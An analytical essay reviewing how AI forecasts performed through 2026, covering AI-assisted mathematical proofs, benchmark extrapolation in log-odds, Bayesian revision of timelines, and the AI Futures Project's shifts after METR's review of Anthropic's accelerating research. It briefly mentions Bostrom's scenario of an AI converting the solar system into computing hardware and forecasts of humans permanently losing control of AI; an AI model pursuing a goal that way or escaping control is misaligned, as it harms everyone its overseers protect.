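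*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four things to check: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the checking program. To rule out a bug, the two organizations used several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

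The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, while Alpöge claims to have proved a more general version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

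OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is less secure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani* reports that in early December the solution was still less certain than the Riemann proof. It also mentions claims that OpenAI relied on other researchers' work more than it admitted. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that two days later nobody outside their team had checked it.

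A third Millennium problem concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and OpenAI also claims to have solved half of it. Five physicists the company had brought together said on 10 November that they were satisfied that the Lean code proves the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that OpenAI hasn't published the 1,147-page written proof and that the other half of the problem remains open.

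Whether these results settle the survey question depends on how much human help it allows. Alpöge guided Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis and worked with it repeatedly, so the best-verified proof isn't the clearest example of AI solving a problem alone. OpenAI's model seems to have worked more independently, but its proof is less well verified. Even on a strict reading, 2054 now looks far too late. In October OpenAI released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt.

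### Executives and yearly predictions

Executives of AI companies have erred in the other direction, forecasting advances too early. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, counts two such forecasts as failures: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and Elon Musk's that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. Amodei's forecast is hard to grade fairly without knowing whose code he meant, since AI companies use AI for coding far more than most firms do.

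Todd suggests that whatever executives expect within six months will take between six and 18 months. This correction might make Amodei's forecast accurate, but not Musk's. According to Intelligibberish, Musk has predicted AGI within a year for several years running and moves the date each January. If he keeps doing this, he may eventually be right, but his final forecast will deserve no more credit than the earlier ones.

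Each annual edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, 48% were full hits, and the score rises to 57% if partial hits count as half. By July 2026, predictions about companies and their products had done best, at 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics and investment had done worst, at 38%.

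Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It counted this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. So forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities could still expect governments and investors to act sooner than they did.

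The report argues that its forecasters deserve more credit than a coin-flipper with the same score, because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. Readers can't test this because the predictions have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would show that the forecasters were far too cautious if they had given each prediction a 20% chance, and far too confident if they had given each one 90%.

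### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd blames his misses partly on forecasting, in many cases, halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, but progress continued to follow it.

Cotra's forecast for the time horizon shows how much depends on this choice. The longest horizon was 4.8 hours in late November 2025, 13 months before her deadline. METR's three doubling times extend it as follows:

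| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 18 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 40 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 110 hours |

Her median of 24 hours was much closer to the oldest trend. She couldn't have used METR's 89-day figure, which came out later that month, and a median between two plausible trends is a sensible choice. But the range around her median was too narrow. Someone who thinks the slowest and fastest trends are equally likely should put the 80th percentile near 110 hours, not 40.

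Todd's other mistake was to read low benchmark scores on an ordinary percentage scale. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as being about as large as one from 10% to 20%, when he had previously compared it to one from 10% to 12%. The more exact measure is the log-odds of a score p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a model's ability rises steadily, its score typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. On the log-odds scale this curve becomes a straight line, which is much easier to extend. FrontierMath gives these values:

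| Date | Best score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 | −0.38 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 | 2.75 |

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the score eight months later. The score had risen by 38.7 percentage points in about a year, so adding two-thirds of that rise would give a forecast of 67%. The log-odds of the score had risen by 3.52. Adding two-thirds of that, or 2.34, would bring the log-odds to 1.97, which corresponds to a score of 88%. This second forecast is much closer to the actual score of 94%.

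This success depends on which score the forecaster starts from. OpenAI claimed a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from that figure would have predicted 52% on the percentage scale and 54% in log-odds. Even on the better scale, a forecaster still has to choose between a fast trend and a slow one.

Log-odds also help explain why the survey's forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Near the top of a test, gaining a few percentage points takes a lot of progress. The best score was about 72% after o3, and rising from there to 88% is as large a step in log-odds as rising from 24% to 47%.

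Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on revenue and other real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Few people in late 2024 had seen a company's annualized revenue grow the way Anthropic's and OpenAI's went on to.

### What the record cannot show

If the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all happened because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, they are closer to one failure than three. Equally careful forecasters would then have done well or badly on the whole list depending on whether they guessed that single change correctly. The record contains too few changes of trend to show who is good at predicting the next one.

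People also tend to choose forecasting questions about things that can be measured, which is where AI does best. Half of AI Digest's survey, for example, concerned scores on tests related to AI research. Forecasts of how well AI would handle vague instructions or office politics might have overestimated its progress.

The AI Futures Project, Cotra, Todd and the State of AI Report graded their own forecasts and published their reasons, which lets others object. Several were hard on themselves, but all of them still decided which forecasts to include and what counted as close. Cotra also used two AI models to help with the grading, and they gave different answers about the birthday party and the video.

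Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also weak evidence of who is right on longer-range questions. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean, so no benchmark result could show whose predicted date is better.

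Catastrophe is even further from anything forecasters have scored. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The best-known example is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI given the goal of proving the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. That story illustrates how a harmless goal might lead to disaster, but it doesn't predict that an AI able to find the proof would be dangerous. The article also says such an AI's ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

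Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026 and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems that year. If no such loss of control happens by 31 December, she will score only slightly better than someone who gave it a 10% chance, and that small difference won't show who understood the danger better.

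## How forecasters change their dates after new evidence

Progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than most people had forecast, and many of them have since changed their dates. Changing dates is reasonable in itself, because a forecaster who never did so would be ignoring new evidence. But forecasters should make the change when the evidence appears, and its size should match the strength of that evidence.

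### What good revision requires

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change. It works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive in 2027, and an outside evaluator is about to report on the pace of progress at an AI company. She thinks the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding that the pace has doubled if a SAR is coming in 2027, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the evaluator finds a doubling, the forecaster's odds triple from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%.

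If the evaluator had found no doubling, her probability would have fallen to 11%. Beforehand, she thought there was a 28% chance of finding a doubling and a 72% chance of finding none. The weighted average of her two possible new probabilities was therefore 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, or 20%, which equals her original probability.

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average for next month were 30%, she would already have a reason to say 30% today.

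### Why a median date can slip without bad news

A forecaster's median date can move later even if her estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed. Suppose she thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, and at the start of 2027 her median date is the start of 2030. Her yearly chance must be about 20.6%, because the chance of three years passing without the milestone is then 0.794³, or about 0.5. If 2027 passes without it, the median is still three years away, so it is now the start of 2031. A newspaper could report a one-year delay, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in a year when she thought it probably wouldn't.

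Her probabilities did follow the rule. At the start of 2027, she put the chance of arrival before 2030 at 50%. There was a 20.6% chance that this would rise to 100% within the year, and a 79.4% chance that it would fall to 37%, as it did. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average 50%.

A long late tail makes the median slip further. In an earlier example, a forecaster gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% each in 2029 and 2030, and 30% in the following decade. Her median starts in the middle of 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone, her median moves to about September 2032, more than two years later.

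If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, the old forecast's median date moves later as time passes, because the dates already past are ruled out. The effect of new evidence is the difference between the new median and this adjusted one. If the new median is earlier than the original, the evidence must have been strong enough to outweigh the shift caused by the passing of time.

### The longer dates of December 2025

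Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have revised their dates in public more often than almost anyone. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a five-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, praised it on Astral Codex Ten as mostly right, but he also listed some mistakes. For example, the US limited chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy earlier than Kokotajlo expected.

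Their median dates have since moved as follows:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the group's new model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, used for AI 2027.

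Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, nine months without it would have moved the median by only nine months. Most of the change therefore came from new modelling and new judgements.

Newspapers described the change as a retreat. The Guardian's report spread widely, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) retold it under a headline saying that the expert had changed his mind. tportal's Croatian version, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"), said Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. The tportal article also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the team's dates were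 already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

In Japan, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reported that forecasters had postponed their dates by about four years, to May 2031 for an AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributed the delay to physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips. Limits on computing power did contribute, but the forecasters attributed more of the change to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research.

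The newspapers correctly reported that the dates had moved later, but they measured the change from 2027, which had never been the team's median. Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The group corrected the comparison in its January 2026 clarification.

Some of the confusion comes from how the AI 2027 team wrote its scenario. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter told one of the scenario's authors that Kokotajlo seemed to find his "mode" (the most likely outcome) by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, a method that tends to give dates that are too early.

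A scenario writer who always picks the likeliest next event can put a milestone too early, even as a guess at the most likely date. Suppose the milestone needs two independent steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. The writer would give each step one year and put the milestone two years away. But the chance of finishing in two years is only 16%, while the most likely total is four years, at 33%.

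### April and August 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and gave four main reasons:

- It switched to METR's newer task suite, Time Horizon 1.1.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

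These four pieces of evidence overlap. The new suite and the new models were the main grounds for the shorter doubling time, and one of those models was also the reason for the lower requirement. A forecaster who moved her date once for each item would count the same results two or three times.

A simple calculation shows which change mattered most. Starting from an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, steady doubling would take this long to reach each requirement:

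| Doubling time | Three years of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 months | 59 months |
| 4 months | 49 months | 43 months |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by 6 to 9 months. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier than any of these dates because he expects the doublings to speed up. That expectation also makes his dates less sensitive to both changes.

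The group also mentioned evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the group respects still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions little weight because many other researchers disagree, but pointed out that if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason for doubt.

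In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's date moved more than that. His median for an AC was about 26 months away in April and 15 months away in August, only four months later. He followed the group's model closely, but made its date one month earlier because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed of AI 2027, which would put an AC in mid-2027.

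Lifland instead set his date later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thought that 2030 looked more accurate. If his November forecast is right, both dates were too late and the model's was closer. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

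The forecasters' ranges still overlapped a good deal. Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance of an automated coder (AC) by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027, so even the most cautious of them thought coding automation within a year was a real possibility.

In August the authors also changed the question they were forecasting. They had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some authors had assumed one thing while the published documents implied another. They decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Someone who had allowed for a slowdown would therefore get an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

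### What changed in November

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group moved its dates again. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. AI 2027 doesn't reach that speedup until five months later. In August, however, the group had found that AI's help with research was well behind the scenario's schedule.

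Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, this had less than a 4% chance. They used the small part of the model's output that did fit rather than rebuild the model in five days.

Each of the model's simulations uses different values for the uncertain inputs. The authors kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress in November 2026 matched METR's figure, and used those to forecast what came next. This method applies Bayes' rule in its simplest form, giving zero weight to simulations that don't match the evidence and dividing the probability among the rest.

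In the remaining simulations, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The authors then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the median date later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, since the part due to AI grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. But in the simulations that met only the first condition, that part had typically been growing even faster.

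The group also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
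| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress can sustain itself | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The date estimated from research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Uplift per point gives December if we assume that employees' reports of uplift are accurate, and July if we assume that AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago, so the whole speed-up happened in the past year.

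Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research, which would make the date earlier. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make dates based on their reports too early.

The resulting forecasts were a likely SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. These are consistent only if TED-AI follows a SAR quickly. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by then must think that, if a SAR arrives in that time, there is about a 70% chance that TED-AI does too.

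Lifland changed his forecast more, moving his median for a SAR by about three years. In August he had given a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Since a SAR must also be an AC, he had probably given a SAR at most about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Going from 15% to 50% requires evidence almost six times as likely if a SAR is coming by then as if it isn't.

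### Why the model was wrong

The authors described their analysis of the model's inputs and structure as highly preliminary. One of their leading candidates is that coding by AI close to an automated coder (AC) already helps research more than the model assumes. If so, a large acceleration can come before coding is fully automated.

In the median matching simulation, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. The unpublished results for Claude Opus 5 that Halstead cited in August had suggested something similar, but in response Lifland only slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale.

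Evidence from the companies casts doubt on such a high level of taste. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, and credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra models.

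If AI's taste is lower than the matching simulations assume, something else must be causing the acceleration, and February 2027 could be much too early. Selecting simulations can correct a model's inputs, but it can't correct a mistake that all the simulations share. Fewer than 4% of the simulations reach 1.7, so the February date also depends on the most extreme part of the model, which nobody has tested.

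In December 2025 the authors corrected their old model, which had exaggerated AI's early effect on research. Within a year, METR's findings suggested that the revised model underestimated that effect. Correcting one mistake can make a forecast less accurate if another mistake had been cancelling it out.

### Other forecasters' changes

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast for AGI earlier at least twice in 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January that AGI was five to ten years away (2031 to 2036). A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years (2028 or 2029), according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

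Hassabis moved the early end of his range by more than two years and the late end by about seven, so he now expects AGI sooner and claims to know the date much more precisely. The added precision needs its own justification. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he thinks AGI after 2029 is unlikely or nearly impossible. In April he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

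His definition of AGI may also have changed. In January he required every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as well as physical skills such as those of athletes. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his current standard as the full range of human cognition. His proposed test is whether a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could derive general relativity, which would not measure physical skills. If he no longer counts those skills, some of the change in his dates comes from the narrower definition rather than from faster progress.

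Hassabis said in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". If he expects to keep moving his date earlier, he should already have given an earlier one. But two changes in the same direction are weak evidence of a habit, since they would happen half the time if each change were equally likely to be earlier or later. He has also said that he used some urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, so his statements may not be plain estimates.

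The Decoder reported in December 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, saw a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (*Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). By "minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected it in roughly two years, and full AGI three to six years after that.

Inc. Russia reports that he has since raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, while researchers using AI were announcing major results in mathematics and physics. The article doesn't quote him or say where he gave the new figure, so it needs confirming. It also says only "AGI", which readers could easily mistake for full AGI.

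If the report is right, Legg's change is larger than it appears. If the chance of AGI arriving stays constant over time, a 50% probability over two years falls to 29% after one year without AGI. Raising 29% to 65% takes evidence about 4.5 times as likely if AGI arrives in time as if it doesn't, while raising 50% to 65% takes evidence about 1.9 times as likely. The difference would be smaller if Legg had always thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the second year than in the first.

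On the prediction platform Metaculus, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while the other forecasters here moved theirs earlier. The later date doesn't by itself show that Metaculus users were less impressed by the year's progress. If the chance of reaching the milestone were the same every year, eleven months without it would delay the median by eleven months, so a shorter delay would mean that users had become more optimistic. They also made these forecasts several months before METR reported on Anthropic.

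In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would keep doubling every 170 days. At that rate, AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks with 80% success. He didn't have much confidence in extending the trend that far, partly because growth in computing power might slow and partly because the trend might steepen.

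In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he later revised his forecast towards faster progress. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. He named the quantity and the size of his error, so others can see what he changed. He also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. Naam thinks the gap is far larger and widening, and wants forecasters to revise towards slower progress.

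### Was the evidence available earlier?

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier. On his blog, thezvi, he asks what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. His complaint applies the rule about expected probabilities, since a forecaster who could guess what METR would find should have changed her forecast before METR found it.

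Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Both figures are for the overall pace, so AI's own part would be somewhat smaller, but they were already high for a forecasting model that put the chance of 1.7 below 4%.

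Other evidence was private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

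METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have known this in August.

Forecasters also had reasons to discount what the companies said. AI companies benefit when investors believe progress is fast, and outsiders could not check their figures. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After an independent finding, someone who distrusted the companies should change their forecast much more than Mowshowitz did, since he says he had already made his major changes.

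On balance, his criticism holds for September and October but is weaker for the summer. The AI Futures Project could have responded to the system cards when they came out, and part of its November jump was a delayed reaction to them. Revising only once a quarter makes such delays likely. A forecaster who says in advance which results would change her dates can respond as soon as one appears.

### How much weight one redacted report can bear

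The opposite concern is that the group moved too far on evidence that few people can examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of an intelligence explosion who thought the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs better and much more concrete evidence.

METR's independence has limits too. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR would now require someone in that position to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. This makes the redactions matter more, though it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

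Even modest doubt about a report should greatly weaken its effect on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 15% chance of a SAR in 2027. She thinks a fully reliable evaluator would have a 50% chance of finding a doubling if a SAR is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Learning that the evaluator found a doubling then raises her probability to 64%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the study is flawed, and that a flawed study would find a doubling 30% of the time whether or not a SAR is coming. The same finding raises her probability only to 38%.

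The choice of models could be one such weakness. When METR included all developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of the range Greenblatt expected.

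On 18 November, eight days after the update, better but less dramatic evidence came from a second company. OpenAI published its own figures showing only a small rise in the rate at which its models improve. Its index has grown about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, although the two rates come from different versions of the index.

A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff supports the lower figure. The company asked what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team with the agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without the agents, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. The answer about computing power implies a multiplier of about 1.4 if labour and computing power matter equally.

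Under Cotra's assumptions, including that software provided 60% of the old growth, an uplift of 1.4 to 1.7 makes overall progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's index shows a similar speedup, though both numbers are rough. Staff may have imagined going back to older agents rather than to none, in which case the survey understates AI's total help. Still, an uplift of 1.4 to 1.7 is far below the roughly 12 that Anthropic's employees reported.

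Slower progress at OpenAI doesn't rule out a SAR in 2027, because only one company has to build it. But it makes it more likely that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up or from a one-off gain. So a forecaster who moved her date because of METR's report should move it part of the way back.

The agreement between the group's methods is less reassuring than it seems because METR's findings, the employees' reports and the automation data all describe Anthropic. If that company had an unusual year, most of the dates in the group's table would be too early. The other two sources still give dates of late 2027 and mid-2028 without METR's report, but excluding everything from Anthropic would remove most of the evidence for the change in dates. A study with similar access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would therefore be more useful to forecasters than a second one at Anthropic.
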